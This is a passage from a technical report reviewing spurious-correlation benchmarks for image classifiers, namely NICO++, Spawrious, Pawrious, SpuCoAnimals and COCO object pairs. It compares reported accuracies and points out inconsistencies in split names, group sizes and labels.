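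The averages obscure a low score on indoor photographs. In the last row, where every training image came from sand, winter, dark, grass, water or autumn, plain training recognised only 58.2% of the objects photographed indoors, compared with 75% to 80% in the other three target contexts. Training on the target contexts raised the indoor figure to 79.1%, so the indoor photographs are not much harder in themselves.

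ImageNet pretraining may matter more than any of the methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) recommended starting from self-supervised or random weights, because ImageNet's images and labels may resemble those of the test domain. Zhang and colleagues had raised a similar worry about backgrounds, since a network that has already seen ImageNet's wide range of settings may know something about contexts that are supposed to be new. When they repeated the first experiment with random weights, plain training fell from 77.5% to 54.0%, and the best method reached 56.3%. Some of that drop reflects the smaller amount of training data, so it is unclear how much comes from losing prior knowledge of the test contexts.

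Accuracy on NICO++ is stable across random seeds. With plain training, its standard deviation was 0.10 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.82 on PACS, DomainNet, VLCS and Office-Home. Zhang's team argue that this stability also leaves less to gain from using test data to choose a lucky run.

### Which split contains a spurious correlation

In the experiments above, all categories share the same training contexts, so no context appears only with particular labels. These experiments test domain generalization more than reliance on a misleading background. Zhang and colleagues added two designs, "random" and "compositional", in which every category has its own mix of contexts. Only the random split is designed so that the main training contexts can be misleading.

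In the random split, each category has two dominant contexts, drawn from the common ones, and all its images in those contexts are used for training. Another 12 contexts supply 50 training images each, and the remaining six are used for testing. The draw is separate for each category, so grass might be a dominant context for dogs in training and a test context for sheep. A network that has learned to associate grass with dogs may then mislabel the sheep.

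The compositional split removes this conflict. It sets aside four contexts for training only, and each category takes its two dominant contexts from those four. Of the other 16 contexts, 12 supply 50 training images each and four are for the test. No category's dominant context ever appears in the test, so an association between grass and dogs would have no sheep on grass to spoil. (Weaker conflicts seem possible among the 12 minor contexts.)

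| | Plain training | Best method | Trained on target contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.19 | 77.37 (StableNet) | 84.60 |
| Compositional | 78.01 | 79.62 (EoA) | 86.18 |

StableNet, from the same research group, weights the training images to make the network's features less dependent on one another. Plain training scores 10.4 points below the target-trained network in the random split and 8.2 points below it in the compositional split. The spurious correlation might therefore lower performance by about two points, though the splits also differ in other ways, such as the number of test contexts.

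The two-point drop is much smaller than the drop on Waterbirds, partly because these are average accuracies rather than worst-group accuracies. The correlation is also weak. With 80 categories and two dominant contexts for each, every common context is dominant for about 16 categories, so grass may narrow the choice of label but cannot identify one as water does in Waterbirds.

### SubpopBench's 360 groups

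Yang and colleagues converted NICO++ into a worst-group task for SubpopBench. They used the training data from one track of a public NICO challenge, which has 60 categories and six contexts (autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water), making 360 groups. They set aside 25 images from each group for validation and 50 for testing, and used the rest for training. Groups with fewer than 75 images appear only in the validation and test sets.

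The resulting dataset has 62,657 training images. The largest group has 811, which is consistent with the 886 images of dogs in water minus 75, and the smallest has none. Yang's team list unequal contexts, unequal classes and combinations absent from training as difficulties, but not spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues later gave NICO++ a negative K.

The missing combinations in SubpopBench differ from the new contexts in Zhang's experiments, where no category appears in the test contexts during training. In SubpopBench, a category may have no autumn photographs in the training data while many other categories do, so a network can learn that autumn makes the missing category less likely. In SubpopBench's formula, the probability of the autumn attribute given the missing category's label is zero in the training data, so a classifier that fitted the training proportions exactly would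 never predict that label for an autumn photograph. The context can therefore mislead a network even though a measure of correlation over all 360 groups would be low.

ERM's worst-group accuracy on this version is 35.0%, far below its scores on Waterbirds and MetaShift, but some of the test groups are too small for this figure to be reliable. The test set has 17,483 images, instead of the 18,000 it would have with 50 per group, and the validation set has 8,726 instead of the expected 9,000.

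The scores give a better idea of how small the groups are. Class reweighting scored exactly 25.0% in all three runs, and CRT scored 33.3%. Neither score is possible in a group of 50, because 25.0% requires a group size divisible by four and 33.3% requires one divisible by three. The smallest candidates are groups of four and three images with one correct answer each, or a single group of 12 with three or four correct. The percentages don't rule out larger groups, up to 48. But three other methods averaged 30.6% over three runs, which is what two runs at 33.3% and one at 25.0% would give. This suggests that accuracy moves in large steps, as it would with a dozen images or fewer. In a group of four, one photograph changes accuracy by 25 points, whereas the smallest test group in Waterbirds has 642 images.

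Taking the minimum over so many groups also lowers the score by chance. If a network had an 80% chance of recognising the object in any image, and every group had 50 test images, the worst of the 360 groups would still typically score about 62%. The effect is tiny in Waterbirds, which has four large groups. Differences of a few points between methods on SubpopBench's NICO++, such as 35.0% for ERM and 38.0% for DFR, are therefore weak grounds for preferring one. Converting NICO++ to worst-group accuracy loses its most stable feature, the average accuracy over thousands of photographs.

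### Foxes, wolves and other small tasks

As with MetaShift, later papers use the name NICO++ for much smaller tasks. Yadav and colleagues reduced the dataset to foxes and wolves. The training images show both animals on grass, outdoors, on rock and in water, and the test images show them in autumn and in dim light.

| | Grass | Outdoor | Rock | Water | Autumn (test) | Dim (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
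| Fox | 401 | 161 | 152 | 186 | 184 | 113 |
| Wolf | 239 | 325 | 265 | 277 | 200 | 152 |

Yadav's team describe the four training backgrounds as spurious, but they correlate only mildly with the animal. The best rule that uses only the context, "fox on grass, wolf everywhere else", is right for 1,268 of the 2,006 training images (63%), while answering "wolf" every time is right for 55%. A low score on this task is more likely to come from the new contexts or the resemblance between the two animals than from a strong link between animal and background.

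ERM reached 74.9% worst-group accuracy, GroupDRO 76.1%, DFR 87.3% and Yadav's own method 87.4%. The standard deviations for the last two were almost four points. DFR's score may also need a caveat, because the validation set here consists of 115 autumn and dim photographs. If DFR retrained its last layer on them, it had already learned from the contexts that were meant to be new. The set is small even for choosing settings, with only 20 foxes in dim light.

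Wizwand's *NICO++* page of benchmark results lists other reduced versions, including bikes against motorbikes and cars against trucks, and a bias-discovery task labelled 75/90/95, apparently for three strengths of correlation. Scores from these tasks, from SubpopBench and from Zhang's original splits have little in common beyond the source of the photographs.

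## Spawrious: generated images with controlled backgrounds

Lynch and colleagues generated the images in Spawrious in 2023 with Stable Diffusion v1.4, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The images show four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). MetaShift and NICO++ depend on what people have photographed, but Lynch's team could generate any breed in any setting. This let them build six tasks in which the link between breed and background is perfect or nearly perfect in training and reverses in the test.

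### Prompts, filter and image count

Every description followed the template "one [fur] [animal] [pose] [location], [time of day]" and ended with a fixed list of style words, such as "hyperrealistic", "cinematic" and "close up". For example, a prompt might describe a brown corgi running on a beach at sunset. The fur could be black, brown, white or unspecified, and the dog could be sitting, running or in no particular pose. The published list of times has six entries, which gives the 72 combinations the paper mentions (4 × 3 × 6), but "bright sunny day" appears twice in the list, so only 60 are distinct.

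Lynch's team chose breeds because they are harder to tell apart than unrelated objects. They tried dozens of settings and dropped the ones that looked too simple.

Stable Diffusion sometimes left out the dog that the prompt asked for. To remove such images, Lynch's team ran a captioning program, ViT-GPT2, and kept an image only if its caption contained a keyword such as "dog". The filter seems to have worked. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, later ran SAM3, a model that outlines whatever object a prompt names, and it found a dog in more than 99.9% of the images. But the word "dog" fits all four breeds, and Lynch's team don't describe any check of the breed. If Stable Diffusion drew a labrador when the prompt asked for a bulldog, the image would pass the filter with the label "bulldog".

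Spawrious has 152,064 images. The paper reports 3,168 images for each combination of breed and setting, but 24 combinations of that size would total 76,032, exactly half the dataset. These figures are consistent if each combination has two batches of 3,168.

### One-to-one correlations

In the one-to-one (O2O) design, each breed has its own background. With S for the background, C for the breed, and 𝟙(·) equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the condition for every matched pair of background s_i and breed c_i is

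$$\text{corr}_{train}\big(\mathbb{1}(S=s_i),\,\mathbb{1}(C=c_i)\big) > 0, \qquad \text{corr}_{test}\big(\mathbb{1}(S=s_i),\,\mathbb{1}(C=c_i)\big) < 0$$

There are easy, medium and hard versions. This is O2O-Hard:

| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | Mountain |
| Dachshund | 97% mountain, 3% beach | 87% mountain, 13% beach | Snow |
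| Labrador | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | Desert |
| Corgi | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | Jungle |

If the two environments are equally large, 92% of each breed's training images show its own background and 8% show the beach. A rule that looked only at the background would get about 94% of the training images right, counting one lucky guess in four on the beach. It would get every test image wrong, because each breed now stands where another breed used to be. (O2O-Medium has one exception. Its test corgis are in snow, which no training image shows.)

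The correlation between "jungle" and "bulldog" is 0.98 in the first environment and 0.91 in the second. Lynch's team included this rather faint difference so that a method such as IRM or GroupDRO could detect that the background predicts the breed less reliably than the dog's appearance does. In the test data, the correlation is −0.33, the lowest value possible with four equally common breeds and backgrounds.

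### Many-to-many correlations

In the many-to-many (M2M) design, two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share another two. In the test, the pairs of breeds swap backgrounds. Lynch's team illustrate this with two groups of animals that live in different regions in summer and trade places in winter. One of the three splits looks like this:

| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
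|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Dirt | Jungle | Half snow, half beach |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Dirt | Half snow, half beach |
| Labrador | Snow | Beach | Half dirt, half jungle |
| Corgi | Beach | Snow | Half dirt, half jungle |

The correlation now holds between groups. With S_j for a pair of backgrounds and C_j for the pair of breeds that goes with it,

$$\text{corr}_{train}\big(\mathbb{1}(S\in S_j),\,\mathbb{1}(C\in C_j)\big) = 1, \qquad \text{corr}_{test}\big(\mathbb{1}(S\in S_j),\,\mathbb{1}(C\in C_j)\big) = -1$$

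A method that compares the two environments can reject the rule "dirt means bulldog", because it is true in the first environment and false in the second. But no training image in either environment contradicts the rule "dirt or jungle means bulldog or dachshund", which is false for every test image. In the one-to-one design, the beach images at least show all four breeds in the same place.

The background does not distinguish the two breeds within a pair, so a network that used only the background would get half of the pooled training images right. In both designs, Lynch's networks scored 98–99% on new images from the training combinations, so they had evidently learned to tell a bulldog from a dachshund in familiar settings. In the reversed test, they often chose a breed that had appeared with that background in training. For example, ERM labelled bulldogs in snow "labrador". On O2O-Hard,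 where the test dachshunds are in snow, its most common error was to label them "labrador" too.

The names of the many-to-many splits are unreliable. The paper's table lists the split shown above as M2M-Easy, but the paper presents the bulldog in snow as an example from M2M-Hard. According to the same table, bulldogs in M2M-Hard appear in snow only during training. Roder and Schweighofer noticed that the names differ between the paper and the released code, and followed the code. Lynch's own scores presumably came from the code too, but this is uncertain, so each score below keeps the split name used in its source.

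### The 2023 scores

Lynch's team compared six methods using the DomainBed versions, in which each method receives the two training environments. Two of the methods, MMD-AAE and CausIRL, have not appeared earlier in this report. Both make the network's features similar across environments. MMD-AAE uses a second, adversarial network to do this, and CausIRL compares mixtures of features from different environments.

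| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-18, six splits | ResNet-18, M2M-Hard | ResNet-50, six splits | ResNet-50, M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1 | 47.0 | 70.2 | 58.7 |
| GroupDRO | 63.5 | 52.8 | 72.6 | 60.9 |
| IRM | 60.6 | 44.5 | 71.9 | 60.9 |
| CORAL | 70.8 | 56.5 | 77.5 | 68.0 |
| CausIRL | 70.5 | 56.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9 | 58.3 | 70.2 | 54.4 |

(The paper prints an average of 77.2% for CausIRL with ResNet-50, but its six scores average 77.7%, which puts it ahead of CORAL.)

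With ResNet-50, no method passed 70% on M2M-Hard or M2M-Medium. The best score on M2M-Medium was 67.8%, and ERM scored 53.1%, lower than it did on M2M-Hard. CORAL and CausIRL did well with both ResNets, but MMD-AAE fell from first place with the smaller one to a tie with ERM with the larger one. A vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did worse than either ResNet, averaging 59.4% with ERM and 60.4% with MMD-AAE.

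Lynch's team call their measure simply "accuracy" on the test environment, which would normally mean the average over all test images. Later results make the scores look oddly low for an average. Roder and Schweighofer trained the same kind of network with ERM and reported both measures:

| ERM with ResNet-50 (%) | O2O-Easy | O2O-Medium | O2O-Hard | M2M-Easy | M2M-Medium | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
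| Lynch and colleagues, accuracy | 77.5 | 76.6 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 53.1 | 58.7 |
| Roder and Schweighofer, average | 93.3 | 80.8 | 87.9 | 93.0 | 80.4 | 74.9 |
| Roder and Schweighofer, worst group | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 |

On five of the six splits, the 2023 score is closer to the later worst-group accuracy than to the later average. On O2O-Medium it is far from the worst-group accuracy, so the 2023 scores are probably not worst-group accuracies. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Lynch's team selected models by their accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, where every method scores almost 100%, so this accuracy gave them little basis for choosing. It seems best to read the 2023 scores as averages and to compare them only with one another.

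### What makes the hard splits hard

"Easy", "medium" and "hard" describe how well ERM did. Lynch's team built O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard first, for early experiments, and found the other four by trying 20 random arrangements for each design. They say they have no theoretical explanation for the differences. Choosing a split because ERM fails on it biases the comparison somewhat against ERM, since some of those failures will be bad luck that the other methods do not share. This applies more to O2O-Hard than to M2M-Hard, which did not come from the search.

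The complete reversal of backgrounds between training and test matters more. Waterbirds includes some training birds on unusual backgrounds and keeps half of its test birds on their usual ones. Every Spawrious test image has the wrong background for its class, except the corgis in O2O-Medium, and the many-to-many training sets contain no exceptions.

Removing the exceptions from Waterbirds makes it more comparable to M2M-Hard. When Roder and Schweighofer did this, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 74.9% to 33.4%, well below its 51.3% on M2M-Hard. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports a smaller drop on Waterbirds, from 64.9% to 46.4%, but the result is also below 51.3%. The comparison is rough because Waterbirds has unequal classes and far fewer training images. Still, M2M-Hard appears to be harder than standard Waterbirds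 mostly because it lacks exceptions, and any dataset can be made harder by removing them.

In O2O-Medium, average accuracy is 80.8% and worst-group accuracy is 34.5%. If the four test groups are equally large, the other three average about 96%, so a single pairing of breed and background accounts for most of the errors. This is a good reason to report average and worst-group accuracy together.

Some errors might come from the image generator. Stable Diffusion was trained on web images and may draw a dachshund in snow differently from one in the jungle. A network could then fail on a new combination of dog and background because the dog itself looks different, even if the network never relied on the background. The generator could also leave regular traces, such as a texture that appears with a particular word in the prompt. Lynch's team did not test for either effect.

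Evidence about breed errors is indirect. Roder and Schweighofer used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to pick the best-fitting breed name for each test image, without training it on Spawrious. It was right for 92% to 97% of the images, depending on the split, and for at least 79.6% in the worst group, so few images can show plainly the wrong breed. But Stable Diffusion and this version of CLIP were both trained on the LAION collections of web images, so they may misrepresent some breeds in the same way.

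Despite these doubts, generated images offer a degree of control that photographs cannot. Every breed appears equally often in every setting, so a researcher can strengthen, weaken or reverse a correlation by recombining the same images, and no group is rare for lack of photographs. The groups are also large, with 3,168 test images per breed, so one image changes a one-to-one group's accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, far less than in SubpopBench's versions of MetaShift and NICO++.

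However, Spawrious controls only the prompt. Stable Diffusion generates the dog and its surroundings together, so researchers can't move a particular dog to another background. Waterbirds allows this because its birds are cut-outs. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, needed pairs of images that differed only in the misleading cue. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, another composite set, as their main benchmarks and kept Spawrious for additional results.

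### Later scores

Later studies have not reproduced the ranking that Lynch's team found in 2023. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, trained ResNet-50 networks on two of the splits. Neither they nor Roder and Schweighofer found CORAL ahead of ERM on M2M-Hard, where it had led by nine points in the 2023 results. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the average in brackets.

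| (%) | O2O-Hard, Roder and Schweighofer | M2M-Hard, Roder and Schweighofer | M2M-Hard, Medina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.7 (87.9) | 51.3 (74.9) | 54.9 (77.4) |
| GroupDRO | 80.1 (90.5) | 47.1 (71.5) | 54.4 (77.7) |
| CORAL | 71.0 (88.6) | 49.8 (74.0) | 53.7 (76.7) |
| DFR | 64.5 (86.5) | 39.1 (67.7) | – |
| Chang's method | 74.9 (90.9) | 66.7 (85.7) | – |
| AutoBackSwap | 81.4 (92.7) | 64.3 (85.7) | – |
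| eX2L | – | – | 66.3 (82.2) |

GroupDRO gains eight points over ERM on O2O-Hard, where it can give extra weight to the rare beach images, but gains nothing on M2M-Hard, where there are no such images. DFR scores below ERM on both. Its last layer needs data in which breed and background are unrelated, and these training sets contain too little of it.

The methods that do help on M2M-Hard all receive extra information about the background. AutoBackSwap, Roder and Schweighofer's own method, cuts out the dogs, fills the holes they leave, and pastes each dog onto a random background. This turns the photorealistic scenes into composites much like those in Waterbirds. The method learns to find the dogs by training on 400 images with coarse masks. Chang's 2021 method uses a mask for every training image to create versions with the object or the background replaced.

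eX2L needs no masks, but it does need background labels. It trains a second network to recognise the background and penalizes the dog classifier for looking at the same parts of the image. Medina's team report a gain of 10.9 points in worst-group accuracy over the best older method they tested. I would be cautious about the size of that gain, because the standard deviation over three runs was 8.7 points and the figure belongs to the best of five variants, the worst of which scored 38.0%. On O2O-Easy, GroupDRO beat all five.

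The choice of pretrained network can matter more than any of these methods. CLIP, with no training on the task, reached 79.9% on the worst group of M2M-Hard, above every trained method in the table. On Waterbirds it reached only 31.5%. Roder and Schweighofer attribute its success on Spawrious partly to the many dog pictures on the web. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar gap between two networks pretrained on unlabelled images. After training on Spawrious, DINO-v2 scored 81% and MoCo-v3 37%. The paper also describes compressing the training set into a few synthetic images for each network. The images made with DINO-v2 showed recognisable breeds, while in those made with MoCo-v3 only the backgrounds were clear.

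### Spurious Vehicles and Pawrious

Roder and Schweighofer also applied the many-to-many design to cars. Their Spurious Vehicles set shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. They generated the images with a newer model, FLUX.1-schnell. The set has 256 images for each of the 16 combinations of vehicle and scene, or 4,096 in total. Half of the combinations are for training and validation, and the other half for testing.

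| Spurious Vehicles (%) | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.5 | 37.9 |
| GroupDRO | 4.8 | 36.9 |
| CORAL | 4.7 | 27.8 |
| DFR | 9.2 | 54.9 |
| Chang's method | 87.5 | 95.3 |
| AutoBackSwap | 87.2 | 95.3 |

These are the lowest ERM scores on any Spawrious-style task. The main difficulty seems to be the link between scene and label, rather than the small training sets or similar-looking classes. The last two methods in the table learned from the same 2,048 or fewer original images and got 95% of the test right, so the vehicles are easy enough to recognise once the scene stops predicting the label. Roder and Schweighofer used settings similar to those for Spawrious instead of tuning each method again, so the standard methods might do somewhat better with tuning.

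Pawrious returns to the structure of Waterbirds, using generated images of dogs. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) made it with a modified version of the Spawrious generator. It has two classes, companion dogs and working dogs, and two backgrounds, snow and jungle. In training, 90% of the companion dogs are in snow and 90% of the working dogs are in the jungle. The test set includes all four combinations of class and background.

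On Pawrious, worst-group accuracy was 75.6% for ERM, 86.7% for GroupDRO and 87.4% for Eisenberg's own method, which scores separate regions of an image for named concepts. The same kinds of training get similar scores on Waterbirds, where ERM has ranged from about 60% to 85%. Generated scenes seem to be about as difficult as pasted birds when there are two classes, two backgrounds and some training images that break the usual pairing of class and background.

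ERM averaged 98.6% on Pawrious but scored only 75.6% on its worst group. If the four test groups were equally large, the average would be below 94%, so the worst group can make up at most 6% of the test images. Scores on that group, such as 19.3% for one of the older concept-based models, fit a group of 135 images. Pawrious therefore gives up the large, equal test groups that are among the main advantages of generating images.

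## SpuCoAnimals and COCO object pairs: setting the correlation in existing photographs

Researchers can also control a correlation without generating images, by choosing which existing photographs enter the training set, as Liang and Zou did in MetaShift's indoor/outdoor task. SpuCoAnimals does this with a much larger set of photographs, from ImageNet, in a task similar to Waterbirds. A benchmark made from COCO varies the correlation between two objects from strongly negative to strongly positive.

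### Birds and dogs from ImageNet

*Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SpuCoAnimals as a more realistic alternative to Waterbirds and CelebA. Its four classes are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Joshi's team merged 59 of ImageNet's bird classes into the first two and about 110 dog breeds into the others. In the training set, landbirds are usually on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,000 training photographs with its usual background and 500 with the opposite one. The test set has 500 photographs for each of the eight combinations of class and background.

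In SpuCoAnimals, the background matches the class in 95.2% of the training images, almost the same share as in Waterbirds. But its classes are equal in size, its training set has 42,000 images instead of 4,795, and its rarest groups have 500 images instead of 56.

Joshi's team used the image-and-text model CLIP to label the backgrounds. They gave it short captions such as "grass background" and chose the one that best matched each photograph. In the bird photographs, they counted grass, forest and tree as land, and lake, river, sea and ocean as water. In the dog photographs, they counted bed, couch and floor as indoors, and grass, park and road as outdoors.

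This method labels a large dataset with little manual work, but the paper reports no human check of the results, and errors would matter most in the small groups. If CLIP wrongly placed 1% of 10,000 landbirds on water, 100 unsuitable photographs would be among the candidates for 500 places. The team also set confidence thresholds, which should remove some errors but probably skew the selection towards photographs with an obvious background.

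Some class labels are also doubtful, so a network that classified these animals correctly would lose points. The published lists put bustards, which live on dry grassland, among the waterbirds, and the American dipper, which feeds in streams, among the landbirds. They also class pugs as big dogs and the tall Ibizan hound as a small dog.

### Scores beside Waterbirds

Joshi's team first trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. With ERM, it had these accuracies:

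| ERM accuracy (%) | Usual background | Opposite background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 78.8 (land) | 33.2 (water) |
| Waterbird | 86.3 (water) | 12.5 (land) |
| Small dog | 89.9 (indoors) | 8.3 (outdoors) |
| Big dog | 78.9 (outdoors) | 10.2 (indoors) |

In three of the four rare groups, the network's accuracy was well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes, so the background was leading it to the wrong answer.

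The team started from random weights because pretraining makes it hard to see what a training method adds. Without pretraining, no method did notably better than chance on Waterbirds. Group balancing, which fills every training batch with equal numbers from each group, scored 50.6% on the worst group. On SpuCoAnimals it scored 41.1%, or 49.1% with data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). GroupDRO scored 36.7% and DFR 42.6%.

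Joshi and colleagues conclude that SpuCoAnimals, unlike Waterbirds, does not require a pretrained network. These scores only weakly support that conclusion. A network that separated birds from dogs but chose at random between the two kinds of each would get about 50% in every group. Group balancing averaged 49.9%. The average rose to 59.9% with augmentation, so the network may have begun to learn the differences between the kinds.

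Joshi, Xue and colleagues later revised *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) and switched to pretrained networks. Their comparison includes three methods that infer the groups from a first network's behaviour. JTT repeats the images the first network misclassified. Spare clusters the first network's early outputs and balances the clusters. EIIL searches for the grouping across which the first network's behaviour differs most, then applies GroupDRO. SSA instead learns to predict groups from labelled validation images. PDE starts with a group-balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data.

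| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Group labels used, apart from tuning | Waterbirds | SpuCoAnimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 80.1 | 39.0 |
| JTT | None | 83.1 | 57.4 |
| EIIL | None | 83.5 | 64.9 |
| Spare | None | 91.6 | 61.6 |
| SSA | Validation | 85.1 | 64.4 |
| DFR | Validation | 90.6 | 66.5 |
| GroupDRO | Training | 85.7 | 67.1 |
| Group balancing | Training | 88.1 | 69.9 |
| PDE | Training | 90.3 | 70.1 |

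The choice of method matters more on SpuCoAnimals, where the best method beats ERM by 31 points, compared with 11.5 on Waterbirds. The methods rank in a fairly similar order on the two datasets, except that Spare falls from first to seventh. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.53 with Spare and 0.83 without it.

Spare's score probably fell because the method relies on the network learning the misleading cue very early in training. Joshi's team tested this on another new dataset, SpuCoSun, in which the label is a type of scene and the cue is a generated object added to it. When each class had a single kind of object, such as golf balls, Spare reached 66.3%. With three kinds per class, which a network learns more slowly, Spare fell to 62.2% and JTT fell from 63.5% to 55.8%. EIIL did not fall, so the explanation doesn't cover every method that guesses groups.

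Group balancing beat GroupDRO on both Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals. Joshi's team suggest that this is because their version of GroupDRO also uses balanced batches. On SpuCoAnimals, these batches repeat each rare image 20 times as often as a common one, so the network soon reaches a low loss on the rare groups. GroupDRO then shifts weight back to the common groups, where the background is helpful. The team write in the revision that group balancing won on every dataset, but their table has GroupDRO ahead on CelebA, 89.4% to 88.6%.

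The drop in scores from Waterbirds to SpuCoAnimals is harder to interpret than the order of the methods. The team used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for Waterbirds, but one pretrained with CLIP for SpuCoAnimals, because an ImageNet network might already have trained on some of the same photographs. The lower scores could therefore come partly from the network. All the Waterbirds figures except PDE's match those in the paper's first version, so the tuning may have differed between the two datasets. The SpuCoAnimals entry for group balancing may be a copying error, since its worst-group and average accuracies (69.9% and 79.1%) are the same as those on SpuCoSun.

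The validation set is another weak point. In the first version, each rare group has only 25 validation images, so one photograph changes the group's accuracy by four points. DFR also fits its last layer on these images, which may be why its score in that version had a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The revision describes the validation set as balanced, with 525 images per class, but 525 images can't be split equally between two groups.

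Later papers used SpuCoAnimals in different forms. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) kept all eight groups and trained from scratch. Its method, CaSN, reached 42.0% when combined with group balancing, less than a point above group balancing alone. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes the dataset as having only two categories, big dogs and small dogs, so its scores are for a different task. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises Joshi's datasets, along with Spawrious and UrbanCars, for covering few correlations in a narrow task with groups known beforehand. It also calls them synthetic, which is wrong for SpuCoAnimals.

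### Pairs of objects in COCO

The COCO benchmark uses a second object, instead of a background, as the misleading cue. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, found that a network trained on COCO recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them. To study such cases one at a time, they built small training sets in which they could set how strongly the two objects were correlated.

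Each task has a main object, which the network must detect, and a second object that may mislead it. Plumb's team found 13 pairs with at least 100 test photographs of every kind: both objects, only the main one, only the second one, and neither. Every training set has 2,000 photographs, and each object appears in half of them. Only p changes, the probability that the main object is present when the second one is. It ranges from 0.025 to 0.975. For a training set of n images, the counts are

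$$n_{both} = n_{neither} = \frac{np}{2}, \qquad n_{main\ only} = n_{second\ only} = \frac{n(1-p)}{2}$$

With bottles as the main object, people as the second and p = 0.95, this gives:

| | Person | No person |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 950 | 50 |
| No bottle | 50 | 950 |

The correlation between the two objects is 2p − 1, here 0.9, about as strong as the link between bird and background in SpuCoAnimals. At p = 0.5 every cell would have 500 images, and the presence of a person would not help predict whether an image contains a bottle. At p = 0.025 the most common cells would be "bottle without person" and "person without bottle", with 975 images each.

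Plumb's team fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on each set and plotted its accuracy for the four kinds of test photograph. Above p = 0.5, the second object helps the network find the main one, but accuracy falls when the main object appears alone. The network also becomes more likely to detect a main object that isn't there when the second one is present. Below 0.5, the pattern reverses, and the network tends to miss main objects that appear beside the second one. Balanced accuracy, the average over the four kinds, drops as p approaches either end of its range.

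This happened for only eight of the 13 pairs. For the other five, balanced accuracy hardly fell as p approached 1, so the networks had evidently made little use of a nearly perfect cue. Plumb's team dropped these pairs, since a method can't correct a reliance that the network doesn't have. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, later made the failure of ERM a formal requirement for such benchmarks. But the eight remaining pairs can't be used to estimate how often networks rely on a correlated object, because Plumb's team chose them for that reliance.

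Which training methods helped depended on the direction of the correlation. Plumb's own method, SPIRE, adds edited copies of training photographs until all four cells are the same size. In the bottle example, it would cover 450 bottles and 450 people with grey boxes in photographs that show both, and paste 450 of each into photographs that show neither. Every cell would then have 950 images. SPIRE had the highest balanced accuracy when p was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Most of the five older methods helped when p was at least 0.9, but only one helped with negative correlations, and only slightly. Plumb's team tuned all the methods on bottles and people at p = 0.95, which may have favoured settings suited to positive correlations. They did not include GroupDRO, so we can infer little from their ranking about the one on Waterbirds.

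### What selection leaves uncontrolled

Selecting existing photographs avoids editing them, but it doesn't control how the objects appear. A racket in a player's hand may be small, tilted and blurred, while a racket photographed alone is more likely to fill the picture. Lower accuracy on lone rackets could therefore come from their size, pose or viewpoint. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that natural photographs from two groups probably differ in more than the chosen object. Other objects can also act as cues, such as a tennis court in a photograph without people.

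In SpuCoAnimals, the mix of species may also differ between backgrounds. Waterbirds photographed on land could include many bustards and cranes but few albatrosses. Joshi's team don't break down the groups by species, so it is unclear how much of ERM's 12.5% on waterbirds on land is due to the background and how much to unusual birds. Waterbirds uses cut-out birds, so its mix of species on each background doesn't depend on where each species is usually photographed.

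Varying p removes part of this uncertainty. The test photographs stay the same, so a difference in size or pose between the test groups can't by itself explain why accuracy changes with p. But raising p also leaves fewer lone bottles in the training set, and the network may do worse on them because it was trained on fewer bottles of that size or in that position. To check whether the network relied on the second object itself, Plumb's team removed that object from photographs and counted how often the prediction changed. For the eight pairs they kept, it generally changed more often as p approached 0 or 1.

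A network can rely on the second object even when the training set is balanced. In the full COCO data, people appear in 54% of all photographs and in 54% of those with toothbrushes, so the two are almost uncorrelated. Yet toothbrush and person was one of 29 pairs for which hiding the second object changed the network's prediction at least 40% of the time.

The supply of photographs also limits selection. About 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO appear together in at least 25 training photographs, but only 13 pairs had enough test images of all four kinds. Many strong natural correlations have too few exceptions to test. People appear in 99% of COCO's tennis-racket photographs. For some object pairs in the full dataset, Plumb's team had to add pictures from Google Images to reach 30 test photographs of each kind.

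## ImageNet-9: separating the object from its background

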